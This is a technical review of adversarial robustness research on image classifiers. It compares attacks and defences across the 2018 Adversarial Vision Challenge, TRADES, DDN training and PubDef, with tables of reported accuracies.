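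### Stronger targeted attacks

Xie and colleagues later released their trained networks, so other researchers could attack them directly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, tested three of them with targeted white-box attacks at a budget of 16/255. Their method, HMCAM, combines the current gradient with earlier ones and adapts the step size for each pixel value. It produces a series of candidate images, using a rule from statistical sampling to either accept each new candidate or keep the previous one.

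The table shows how often each attack produced the attacker's chosen label, so lower figures are better for the defence.

| Released network | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | HMCAM, 10 steps | HMCAM, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5.5% | 31.0% | 17.3% | 35.1% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 4.9% | 27.7% | 14.7% | 31.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 with denoising blocks | 5.0% | 31.6% | 17.5% | 36.4% |

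With ten steps, HMCAM succeeded more than three times as often as PGD against the ResNeXt-101, the type of network that won the contest, but with 100 steps its success rate was less than five percentage points higher. The denoising blocks lowered the success rates of both 100-step attacks on the ResNet-152 by about three and a half points. Adding momentum, the technique behind the winning attacks of 2017, made PGD less successful on all three networks. Better optimisation therefore did not overturn the original results for attacks aimed at random classes.

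### Untargeted attacks

Like Kannan and colleagues, Xie and colleagues ran their white-box tests using only targeted attacks, which are easier to withstand than untargeted ones. They had also trained their networks against attacks with random targets, the same kind of attack they used in the tests.

The benchmark by Dong and colleagues included untargeted attacks, and the ResNet-152 with denoising blocks did best of its eight ImageNet models under white-box attack. They took this result as evidence that PGD adversarial training works on ImageNet. They did not include the same network without the blocks, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much denoising contributed. When attackers could only send queries, two randomised defences, one of them random resizing and padding, kept higher accuracy than the other models in most cases. Dong and colleagues think that random answers mislead attacks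 that estimate a direction from the model's responses.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) gives figures for a much stronger untargeted attack on the released networks. At each step, the attack tried to increase the gap

f_s(x + δ) − f_t(x + δ)

where f_t is the logit of the true class and f_s is the highest logit among all the other classes. The class s can change during the attack, so the attack pursues whichever wrong answer is closest at the time. It took 200 steps and reduced the step size twice along the way. The researchers repeated it from 20 random starting points and counted an image as lost if any run succeeded. They also ran the attack with a fixed, randomly chosen target class, keeping the same number of steps and restarts. All the results come from the first 1,000 test images.

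| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | Budget | Unmodified images | Correct under untargeted attack | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no blocks | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Released, denoising blocks | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Retrained, no blocks | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Retrained, denoising blocks | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

The network with denoising blocks kept 42.6% accuracy under 2,000 steps of targeted PGD but only 7.5% under this untargeted attack. That was a drop of almost nine-tenths from its accuracy without an attack. The restarts and the different loss may explain part of the drop. The switch to an untargeted attack probably mattered more, because the targeted attack with the same number of steps and restarts reached its chosen class for only 38.0% of the images.

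The blocks' advantage also shrank to 1.2 points, which is about 12 images out of 1,000 and could be chance. Xie and colleagues' claim that feature denoising makes networks harder to fool therefore has good support for attacks with random targets and very little for untargeted ones. The competition entry was a different network, so 7.5% is not its white-box score. But it had the same kind of training and did worse than this ResNet-152 after 100 steps of targeted PGD, so there is little reason to expect it to score much higher.

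The local linearization paper offers a partial defence of these networks by suggesting that a budget of 16/255 may be too large for a fair test. Its own training method kept only 6.1% accuracy at that budget, and the researchers found that some changes to the images were no longer subtle. In a photograph of a bobsled, the attack had erased the kerb beside the track and added faint objects to the white background. A person would still recognise many such pictures, but part of the evidence for the correct label had gone. The same objection applies more strongly to the contest's budget of 32.

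For the smaller budget of 4/255, the researchers trained new versions of both networks. Under the untargeted attack, accuracy was 39.7% without denoising blocks and 38.9% with them. Adversarial training therefore still gave substantial protection, but the blocks added no measurable benefit. The random-target attack produced its chosen class for at most 0.5% of the images. Since each network was wrong on about 60% of the images under the untargeted attack, someone who had run only the random-target test could have wrongly concluded that both were almost impossible to fool.

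## 2018: the Adversarial Vision Challenge and its three winning defences

The Adversarial Vision Challenge, part of the 2018 NeurIPS conference, let attackers query the defences they were attacking, which neither the 2017 contest nor CAAD had allowed. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain and the Swiss university EPFL ran it from July to November 2018. The defence track drew 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted attack track 63.

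The Adversarial Vision Challenge gave attackers only the predicted class. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, place it between two earlier contests. The 2017 contest used transfer attacks, which they thought much easier to resist than attacks made for one particular model. The Robust Vision Benchmark, which the Tübingen group had run since August 2017, gave attackers gradients and confidence scores. Brendel and colleagues considered that unrealistic as a security test, and added that defenders can easily mask both.

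Masking gradients does not protect against an attack that uses only the predicted class. At the time, however, such attacks could need more than 100,000 queries per image, and the challenge allowed 1,000. A defence could therefore do well either because it was robust or because the attackers ran out of queries.

### Rules and rounds

The contest used Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. The organisers thought that full ImageNet would require too much computation from entrants, and that CIFAR-10 images were often too small even for people to recognise. They collected their own test photographs and kept them secret.

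Each defence had to be deterministic, always giving the same answer for the same image. This ruled out random resizing and padding in the form that had come second in 2017. Defences also had to be stateless, processing each image without using information from earlier ones. Otherwise a defence could have stored the original image and checked for altered copies, or detected an attack from hundreds of nearly identical images. Each defence had 40 milliseconds per image on a K80 graphics processor, and each attack had 900 seconds for a batch of ten images. If a defence returned no answer for a valid image, the image counted as adversarial.

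Teams could submit up to five entries per track each day. The organisers' system used 200 images to test each new defence against the current top five attacks, and each new attack against the current top five defences. Twice during the contest, the organisers retested all entries and chose a new top five. Attackers and defenders could thus adapt to each other's leading entries.

Running every attack against every defence would have taken too much computing time. For example, 100 attacks, 100 defences, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image would have required two billion queries, or about 925 days on one processor at 40 milliseconds per query. The organisers instead ran all the pairs on ten images, dropped the worse half of the entries, ran the rest on 20 images, and continued until ten attacks and ten defences remained, and only those ran on the full set. This cut the maximum to 82 processor-days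 in the same example, but risked eliminating a good entry based on only ten images. The final round worked the same way but used 500 new images.

### The median smallest perturbation

Earlier contests had fixed a perturbation budget and counted correct answers. This one asked how small a perturbation could fool each defence. With A₅ as the five best untargeted attacks and ŝₐ as the adversarial version of image s that attack a finds for model m, the score was

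dₘ(s) = min over a in A₅ of ‖ŝₐ − s‖₂

score(m) = median over s of dₘ(s)

Suppose two attacks each alter three images. One needs changes of length 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0, and the other needs 0.9, 0.7 and 2.5. The smallest changes for the three images are 0.9, 0.4 and 2.0, so the score is their median, 0.9. The organisers measured these lengths with pixel values between 0 and 1, according to bethgelab's development kit, *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*. A change of length 0.9, spread evenly over the 12,288 numbers in a Tiny ImageNet picture, moves each number by about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

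Taking the minimum for each image makes the score as strict as CAAD's all-or-nothing accuracy. The score equals the L2 budget at which all-or-nothing accuracy under the five attacks falls to 50%. Like accuracy under attack, it is only an upper bound on robustness.

Accuracy on unmodified images also affected the score. According to AIcrowd's official contest page, *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, an image that the model already misclassified counted as a distance of zero. A model that was wrong on more than half of the unmodified images therefore scored zero. If a model was wrong on 30%, the median fell 29% of the way up the remaining images, ranked from most to least fragile. If it was wrong on only 20%, the median fell 38% of the way up. A team could therefore raise its score by improving ordinary accuracy, even if no correctly classified image became harder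 to attack.

Each attack's score was the median size of its perturbations across all images and the five best defences, and lower scores were better. When an attack failed, the organisers recorded a uniform grey image as its result, which counted as a very large perturbation.

### The baselines

The organisers supplied three baseline defences with their weights: an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 with noise inside the network, and a ResNet-50. The noise was "frozen", or fixed in advance, so the network always gave the same answer for a given image. In the original proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had planned to use a ResNet-50 for all three.

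The later account lists the ResNet-50 baseline as "adversarially trained" and describes it in the results as a network with adversarial logit pairing (ALP). These descriptions are compatible because Xie and colleagues class ALP as a type of adversarial training. The baseline was probably the Tiny ImageNet ResNet-50 that Kannan's team released in July 2018, the month the development kit appeared. The type of network, dataset and method all match, and Alexey Kurakin belonged to both teams, but the kit's instructions do not identify the weights. If it was the same model, entrants were comparing themselves with the network that did badly under the longer attacks in *evaluating logit pairing methods*.

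The five untargeted baseline attacks were also fairly weak. Two added random noise, either Gaussian or "salt and pepper" (scattered black and white pixels). A third was a shortened Boundary Attack. The other two were transfer attacks that used the ResNet-50 as their surrogate, one with a single gradient step and one with many. For targeted attacks, the organisers supplied the Boundary Attack, the pointwise attack, and a simple program that blended in a picture of the target class until the model's answer changed.

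The three best defences all used standard networks and some form of adversarial training.

| Place | Team | Networks | Adversarial images used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Petuum-CMU | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | Those that most change the network's own output |
| 2 | Wilson | Two ResNet-18s and an Inception v4 | White-box PGD examples and transferred examples |
| 3 | JeromeR | ResNeXt-50 | The closest that a new L2 attack could find |

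All three clearly beat the baselines under the contest's rules, though only a small part of the improvement carried over to white-box attacks.

### TRADES, the winning method

Petuum-CMU, a team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, trained its networks with the TRADES method. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) explain the method and report that the entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean perturbation length, although the official score was the median.

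TRADES starts from a way of dividing up a classifier's errors. Natural error is the share of unmodified images that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share for which some image within the budget, possibly the original itself, gets a wrong label. The difference is boundary error, the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across:

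robust error = natural error + boundary error

If a network misclassifies 10% of unmodified images and an attacker can change its answer on another 35%, its robust error is 45%. Robust error can never be smaller than natural error. (The account of TRADES in the organisers' chapter prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

Zhang and colleagues use an artificial example to show that reducing one part can increase the other. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε and give neighbouring stripes opposite labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attacker can change its answer.

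Neither kind of error has a useful gradient, because an answer is simply right or wrong. TRADES therefore replaces each with a smooth loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second measures how much f(x) differs from f(x′), where x′ is the perturbed image that changes the network's output most. Reducing this term pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

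The number λ balances the two terms, and a smaller λ gives more weight to robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and attacking it with 20 steps of PGD.

| Weight of the second term (1/λ) | Unmodified images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

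Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 4.3 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 2.4 points and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 3.5. On MNIST, where the task is easier, accuracy on unmodified images hardly changed.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The program adds a tiny amount of random noise to each image, with a standard deviation of 0.001. It can't start from the original image because f(x) and f(x′) would then be identical. Their difference is smallest at that point, so its gradient is zero.
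2. The program takes K steps of PGD to increase the difference between the two outputs:

   x′ ← Π( x′ + η₁ · sign(∇ₓ′ L(f(x), f(x′))) )

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, K was 10 and the step size η₁ was 0.007. The organisers' chapter misprints this formula, putting x′ inside the sign function. The program then computes the gradient of the whole loss, L(f(x), y) + L(f(x), f(x′))/λ, with respect to the weights, averages it over the batch and updates the weights.

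For two-class problems, Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind bounds how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also prove that no tighter bound of this form holds for every classifier and every distribution of data. The training program, however, handles many classes, leaves out one of the functions in the bound and finds only approximate worst cases. The proof therefore explains where the loss came from but guarantees nothing about the trained network.

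The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES kept 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD and 56.4% under 1,000 steps. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47.0% under 20 steps but was slightly more accurate on unmodified images, at 87.3% compared with 84.9% for TRADES.

For the challenge, Petuum-CMU trained the three ResNets separately and added up their logits with fixed weights:

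z(x) = 0.25 · z₁₈(x) + 0.25 · z₅₀(x) + 0.5 · z₁₅₂(x)

The entry returned the class with the highest total, so the ResNet-152 had as much weight as the two smaller networks combined. The team's published algorithm takes the sign of the gradient, as attacks with an L-infinity budget usually do, even though the contest measured perturbations by their L2 norm.

### How TRADES differs from logit pairing

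TRADES and ALP both penalise a network for producing different outputs on a clean image and its adversarial version, but ALP compares logits and TRADES compares probabilities. Suppose a clean image has the logits (4, 1, 0) and its adversarial version has (5, 2, 1). Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the TRADES penalty is 0, but the ALP penalty is 3.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the TRADES penalty as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If p holds the clean probabilities and q the adversarial ones, it is

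KL(p ‖ q) = Σ over classes c of p_c · ln(p_c / q_c)

Comparing probabilities does not in itself stop a network from reducing the penalty by becoming less confident. Dividing the logits (4, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0) by 10, which cut the ALP penalty a hundredfold, also reduces the KL divergence from 1.06 to 0.014. Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as a cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus a term for the network's uncertainty about the clean image. The same division reduces this penalty only from 1.34 to 1.10, because the uncertainty term grows as the network becomes less confident.

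The two methods also choose their training images differently. ALP generates an adversarial image with an attack that pushes the output away from the image's label or, in the ImageNet experiments, towards a chosen wrong label, and then computes its penalty on that image. TRADES uses PGD to search for the image that maximises its own penalty, however the output changes. TRADES therefore trains the network against the largest penalty PGD can find, not only against attacks aimed at particular classes.

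In the version of ALP that Kannan and colleagues recommended, the network also learns the correct labels of adversarial images, whereas TRADES uses labels only for clean images. If the network misclassifies a clean image, the second term of TRADES rewards it for giving nearby images the same wrong label, and only the first term corrects the mistake. But the second term needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled photographs, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

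### Transferred examples and mutual training

The second-placed team, Wilson, consisted of Xuefei Ning, Wenshuo Li and Yu Wang from Tsinghua University. In the organisers' chapter, the team describes mixing white-box and black-box adversarial training. The white-box part used ordinary PGD from a random start, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 1.

The black-box part took three stages:

1. The team trained a network on white-box examples only. It also trained two ordinary classifiers, a VGG11 and an Inception v4, to serve as surrogates along with the organisers' ResNet-18 baselines.
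2. It followed the surrogates' gradients in steps of L2 length, checking each altered image against the adversarially trained network. As soon as that network misclassified the image, the attack stopped.
3. It stored these images and mixed them with fresh white-box examples in every batch while training a new network.

Ensemble adversarial training had also used examples from other networks, but made each one with a single gradient step of fixed size. Stopping early produces a small perturbation for a photograph that the adversarially trained network easily misclassifies, and a larger one for a photograph that it classifies more reliably. The team tried many times to train on transferred examples made without stopping early, but this never improved its results. Because the team made the transferred examples in advance, only the white-box examples could adapt as the new network's weights changed.

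The team also developed mutual adversarial training, in which several networks learn from one another. For each batch, one network receives adversarial images and the others receive the clean versions. The program averages the other networks' probabilities and penalises the first network for departing from that average:

KL( p̄₋ᵢ(x) ‖ pᵢ(x̃) )

Here pᵢ(x̃) holds the probabilities that network i gives for the adversarial image, and p̄₋ᵢ(x) is the average of the other networks' probabilities for the clean image. The program then repeats the procedure with each of the other networks.

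Suppose that two networks give a clean photograph probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for "beagle", and that the only other class is "basset hound". Their average for "beagle" is 0.8. If a third network gives the adversarial version a probability of 0.3, the penalty is

0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 0.53

TRADES would compare the third network's prediction for the adversarial image with its own prediction for the clean image. Mutual training uses the other networks' predictions for the clean image instead, so one network's mistake on that image matters less if the others classify it correctly.

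The method gave promising black-box results on CIFAR-10 but only a marginal improvement on Tiny ImageNet, so it probably contributed little to the team's second place. The final entry combined a ResNet-18 and an Inception v4 trained this way with another ResNet-18 that had ordinary adversarial training. The team said that combining networks helped mainly by raising accuracy on clean images, which adversarial training had lowered. The scoring rewarded this because each misclassified clean image counted as zero. The team ran all its experiments on a single consumer graphics card and found that larger batches could improve the results further.

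### Training on the closest adversarial examples

Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann of ÉTS Montreal, who entered as JeromeR, came third with a single network. They trained it on adversarial examples made with a new attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) presents DDN as a fast way to find the smallest L2 perturbation that changes a network's answer.

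PGD solves an easier problem because it works within a fixed perturbation budget. An attack that looks for the closest adversarial example must keep the perturbation small while also making the network misclassify the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack combines these two aims in a sum weighted by a constant C, and it has to search for a suitable C for each image. If C is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary. On MNIST, the best values of C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵.

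DDN avoids this search by controlling the direction and the length of the perturbation separately. Starting with no perturbation and a length ε₀ of 1, each step of an untargeted attack works as follows:

1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image x̃ₖ₋₁, scales it to length α and adds it to the perturbation:

   δₖ = δₖ₋₁ + α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

2. If the network misclassified the current image, the attacker shortens the allowed length, εₖ = (1 − γ) · εₖ₋₁. If not, the attacker lengthens it, εₖ = (1 + γ) · εₖ₋₁.
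3. The attacker rescales the perturbation to exactly that length and returns any invalid pixel values to the permitted range:

   x̃ₖ = x + εₖ · δₖ / ‖δₖ‖₂

Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05, so a perturbation of length 1 grows to 1.05 after a failure and then shrinks to 0.9975 if the next step succeeds. Once the attack reaches the decision boundary, it crosses back and forth, and the length shrinks slightly with each pair of steps. The step size α also falls from 1 to 0.01, which makes the search finer. At the end, the attacker keeps the shortest perturbation that fooled the network.

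Against an ordinary MNIST network, 100 steps of DDN found perturbations with an average length of 1.46. The Carlini–Wagner attack found slightly shorter ones, at 1.40, but needed about 54,000 gradient computations. On 1,000 ImageNet images, 100 steps of DDN took less than ten minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours. DDN's perturbations were also shorter on average, though it failed on 0.4% of the images. DDN's speed made it practical to run the attack at every training step.

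The defence then minimises the ordinary classification loss on the adversarial image, L(f(x̃), y). If the perturbation to the closest adversarial example is longer than a set maximum (2.0 in the challenge entry), the program shortens it to that maximum. For example, if DDN fools the network with a perturbation of length 0.5, the network trains on that image, which lies just beyond the decision boundary. If fooling the network takes a perturbation of length 3, the program shortens it to 2, and the network trains on an image that it probably still classifies correctly.

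PGD training with the same budget would usually use perturbations close to the full length of 2 in both cases. DDN training starts with short perturbations and lengthens them as the boundary moves away from the image. Like the Wilson team's early stopping, this adapts the difficulty to each image. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that DDN training lacks the theoretical guarantee of Mądry and colleagues' method. They add that PGD training also relies on approximations in practice, so choosing between the two requires experiments.

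They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with three white-box attacks, counting the shortest perturbation that any of them found for each image.

| Network | Unmodified images | L2 budget of 0.5 | L2 budget of 1.0 | Median smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | not given | 0.1% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 56.1% | 24.4% | 0.58 |
| DDN training | 89.0% | 67.6% | 39.9% | 0.82 |

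The last column is similar to the challenge's own score, except that the attackers here had the network's weights. DDN training did better at both budgets and on unmodified images, but the comparison favours it because Mądry and colleagues had trained their network for an L-infinity budget and the test used L2. DDN was also one of the three test attacks, so a network trained on it might have learned to resist that attack specifically. At a budget of 0.5, however, the network kept 68.0% accuracy under DDN and 67.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which gives little sign of this.

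The team took a ResNeXt-50 pretrained on ImageNet and ran DDN training on Tiny ImageNet for nine epochs. The method did not change the network's architecture or slow its inference. Rony and Hafemann (2018) published the code in *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge*, but its example command sets the maximum perturbation length to 1, so anyone reproducing the entry would have to change it to 2.0.

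### The winning attacks

JeromeR also won the untargeted attack track. Its attack used 11 surrogate networks and two gradient attacks, DDN and a one-step method, to produce up to 22 directions for changing each image. For each direction, it sent the defence increasingly altered images until the answer changed, then used binary search to find the smallest change that still worked. If each search took 15 queries, all 22 would use 330 of the 1,000 allowed. The attack then improved its best result with the Boundary Attack.

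This approach depends on choosing good directions, and the team found that adversarially trained surrogates gave better ones. In one example with an adversarially trained target, the direction from an adversarially trained ResNet-101 reached the decision boundary in a much shorter distance than the direction from an ordinary ResNet-101. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect on CIFAR-10. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 84.4% accuracy against adversarial examples from an ordinary surrogate, but only 66.0% against those from a TRADES network.

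Petuum-CMU won the targeted track and came third in the untargeted track using surrogate networks it had trained with TRADES. It ran three gradient attacks on them and kept the smallest perturbation that fooled the defence. The team found that surrogates worked best when they balanced robustness with accuracy on clean images. In the untargeted track, its surrogate was a single ResNet-34, closely related to the networks in its own defence. The leading defences therefore faced attacks built on networks much like their own. This made the contest a harder test of transfer than the 2017 one, where most surrogates were ordinary networks or had only one-step adversarial training.

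Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, who came second in the untargeted track, improved the Boundary Attack's random search. They started from an example transferred from the ResNet-50 baseline, then drew random changes on a 10 × 10 grid, enlarged them to 40 × 40 pixels and left the edges of the picture unchanged. This reduced the search from 12,288 numbers to 300 and concentrated it on the area where the main object usually is. They also recorded which changes had worked and favoured similar ones.

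Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, who came second in the targeted track, used smooth noise patterns because the winning defences of 2017 had tended to remove fine detail. They also steered the search slightly towards the gradients of two baseline networks. Because the search did not follow these gradients exactly, even such simple surrogates made it much faster. With 1,000 queries, the winning untargeted attacks came much closer than the baseline attacks to the strength of white-box gradient attacks.

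## From black-box to white-box: what carried over in the 2018 challenge and later studies

After the Adversarial Vision Challenge, Brendel and colleagues tested whether the defences that had withstood query-based attacks would also withstand attackers with access to the gradients. They compared the three winners with two baselines, a ResNet-50 trained with adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and a standard ResNet-18. They ran the five baseline attacks from the first round, the five best untargeted attacks from the final round, and four gradient attacks with full access to the defence against each network.

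The winners were substantially more robust than the baselines under both sets of black-box attacks. This improvement carried over to the white-box attacks, but only "to a small extent", according to Brendel and colleagues.

### Why a black-box gain can shrink

The challenge scored a defence by the smallest perturbation the attackers found, though a smaller one may have existed. Suppose the closest adversarial example to an image lies at a distance of 0.3, and attackers with 1,000 queries find one at 0.9. A new defence moves the closest example out to 0.5, and the attackers now find one at 1.5. The measured distance has grown by 0.6, but against a perfect white-box attacker the gain is only 0.2. The other 0.4 would disappear with a better search. The small carry-over suggests that much of the winners' gain was also of this kind.

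Some of the winning defences' lead over the ResNet-50 baseline in the black-box comparison may have come from secrecy. The organisers had published the baselines' weights, and two of the five baseline attacks computed their perturbations on the ResNet-50, which made them white-box attacks against that network. The runner-up in the untargeted track also started its search from an example made on the ResNet-50. The organisers supplied no weights for the winning defences. Two of the teams behind those defences, JeromeR and Petuum-CMU, were also among the top three untargeted attackers and had the weights of their own defences, but the attacks they describe used other networks as surrogates. The black-box comparison was therefore probably easier for the winners than for the ResNet-50, and the white-box comparison removed that advantage.

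The final attacks were also much closer in strength to gradient attacks than the first-round attacks were, so a white-box attacker had less to gain. The smallest perturbations these attacks found against the winning defences were clearly visible in images of a lighthouse and a bus, though too small to mislead a person, and hard to see in an image of a parking meter. Brendel and colleagues concluded that operators should not consider a deployed system safe merely because it hides its weights or limits queries.

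The number of steps in the four gradient attacks also matters. ALP networks had looked far more robust under ten attack steps than under several hundred, so short attacks would have made the ResNet-50 look more robust than it was and the winners' white-box gain look too small.

The comparison cannot show that resistance to query-based attacks produces white-box robustness. All three winning teams had trained on white-box adversarial examples, which is the usual way to obtain white-box robustness. Two of them also combined several networks, which can raise ordinary accuracy and therefore the score under any attack. To separate these causes, the organisers would have needed a defence that resisted black-box attacks without training on white-box examples.

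### White-box results for the winning methods

The papers behind the first- and third-placed entries report white-box tests of their training methods. The tests used single networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so they measure the methods rather than the contest entries. Zhang and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network, trained with TRADES at a weight of 1, under white-box and black-box attacks. The perturbation budget was 0.031 (about 8/255) in both cases.

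| Attack | Attacker's gradients come from | Accuracy of the TRADES network |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps | An ordinary network | 87.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps | A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues | 70.1% |
| L-BFGS | The TRADES network | 84.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | The TRADES network | 84.0% |
| DeepFool | The TRADES network | 59.1% |
| PGD with momentum | The TRADES network | 51.3% |
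| PGD, 20 steps | The TRADES network | 49.1% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | The TRADES network | 48.9% |

The network lost only one point of accuracy to transfer attacks from an ordinary surrogate and almost 40 to white-box PGD. Transfer attacks from an adversarially trained surrogate fell between the two. They did more damage than L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner, even though those white-box attacks had access to the network's weights. L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner normally search for perturbations with a small Euclidean length, which is probably why they did poorly under an L-infinity budget.

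Under weak attacks, the less robust of two defences can even score higher. With a weight of 6 on its robustness term, TRADES kept 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, 7.5 points more than with a weight of 1. Under L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner, it scored about three points lower with a weight of 6 than with a weight of 1. These attacks barely reduced accuracy, so the gap mostly reflected the lower accuracy on unmodified images at a weight of 6.

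Rony and colleagues found a similar reversal on MNIST when they compared DDN training with the defence of Mądry and colleagues. At an L2 budget of 1.5, DeepFool alone left the Mądry network with 93.1% accuracy and the DDN network with 92.7%. When they took the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks had found for each image, the figures were 67.3% and 87.2%, and at a budget of 2.0 they were 38.6% and 74.8%. As on CIFAR-10, an L2 budget favours DDN. Even so, an ordinary network kept only 9.2% accuracy at the larger budget, so DDN training clearly provided white-box robustness of its own. For some images, the perturbation that finally fooled the DDN network had changed the digit, for example from a 0 to something like a 6.

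The gap between a network's accuracy under transfer attacks and under white-box attacks also depends on the task. On MNIST, a TRADES network kept 97.6% accuracy under transfer from an ordinary surrogate and 95.6% under 1,000 steps of white-box PGD, a gap of two points. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 38.7 points.

Both methods push the closest adversarial examples further away, which makes them harder to find for every attacker, whether or not the attacker has the model's weights. Adversarial training therefore probably contributed to the white-box gain the organisers observed.

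### A defence trained only on transferred examples

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) built the kind of defence missing from the organisers' comparison. They assume the attacker downloads public models, builds adversarial examples on them and tries these on the target, but cannot train a surrogate or send many queries. They argue that such attacks require the fewest resources, and that companies can counter most others by keeping the weights secret and monitoring queries.

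One study treats transfer attacks as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack method, and the defender picks a network. In a small version with four public models, the study trained four networks, each against attacks transferred from one of the models. If both sides choose at random with the best probabilities, the defender classifies 73.0% of the attacked images correctly. A single network trained against all four models classified between 90.4% and 96.3% correctly, depending on which model the attack came from.

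PubDef trains a network in this second way, with the loss

L(f(x), y) + Σ over i of πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is the version of image x that attack i produced on a public model, and πᵢ is the weight of that attack. In most cases it worked as well to pick one attack at random for each training step. The formula resembles adversarial training, with one crucial difference: the images xᵢ do not depend on the weights of the network in training. The defender can make them once, in advance. For a run of 50 passes through the data, this roughly halves the training time.

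For CIFAR-10, the team trained against four public models: one ordinary, two adversarially trained (one for L-infinity and one for L2 budgets), and one trained to resist corruptions such as blur. It then tested the network against 264 transfer attacks, using 11 attack methods on each of 24 public models, and reported accuracy under the most damaging one. It also used the Square attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps changes based on the target's confidence scores.

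| CIFAR-10 network | Unmodified images | Worst of 264 transfer attacks | Square, 100 queries | Square, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Best adversarial training, same architecture | 85.3% | 68.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 55.2% | 8.8% |

PubDef beat adversarial training by almost 20 points against transfer attacks and lost almost no accuracy on unmodified images. Under transfer attacks, its accuracy was 63.0% on ImageNet, compared with 36.2% for adversarial training, and 50.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 32.8%. Under white-box PGD with enough steps, its accuracy fell to 0%.

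This is the clearest evidence that robustness to transfer attacks need not carry over to white-box attacks at all. PubDef also withstood transfer attacks it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3% under the four attacks used in training and 88.6% under the worst of the other 260. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable perturbations occupy a small set of directions that many models share. In support of this, perturbations made on different adversarially trained models of the same type pointed in noticeably similar directions. A network can learn to withstand those directions and remain weak in others, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers that an attacker can change. PGD on the network itself quickly finds the remaining weak directions. TSAIL's denoiser, also trained on adversarial examples prepared in advance, failed in the same way.

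When the Square attack's query budget rose from 100 to 1,000, PubDef's accuracy dropped from 55.2% to 8.8%, while the adversarially trained network lost only about ten points. PubDef was also less robust than adversarial training against attacks that use only the predicted class. It would therefore probably have done badly in the 2018 challenge. By letting attackers query the models, the challenge seems to have rewarded at least some real robustness, which a contest of transfer attacks alone would not have required.

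Sitawarin and colleagues recommend combining PubDef with a query defence that adds random noise to each input. With the stronger of two noise levels, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy under a Square attack of 1,000 queries, slightly above the 78.9% for adversarial training with the same noise. Most of that protection came from the noise, which raised even the ordinary network's accuracy from 0.2% to 66.2%. Noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on unmodified images to 88.9%, removing much of its original advantage.

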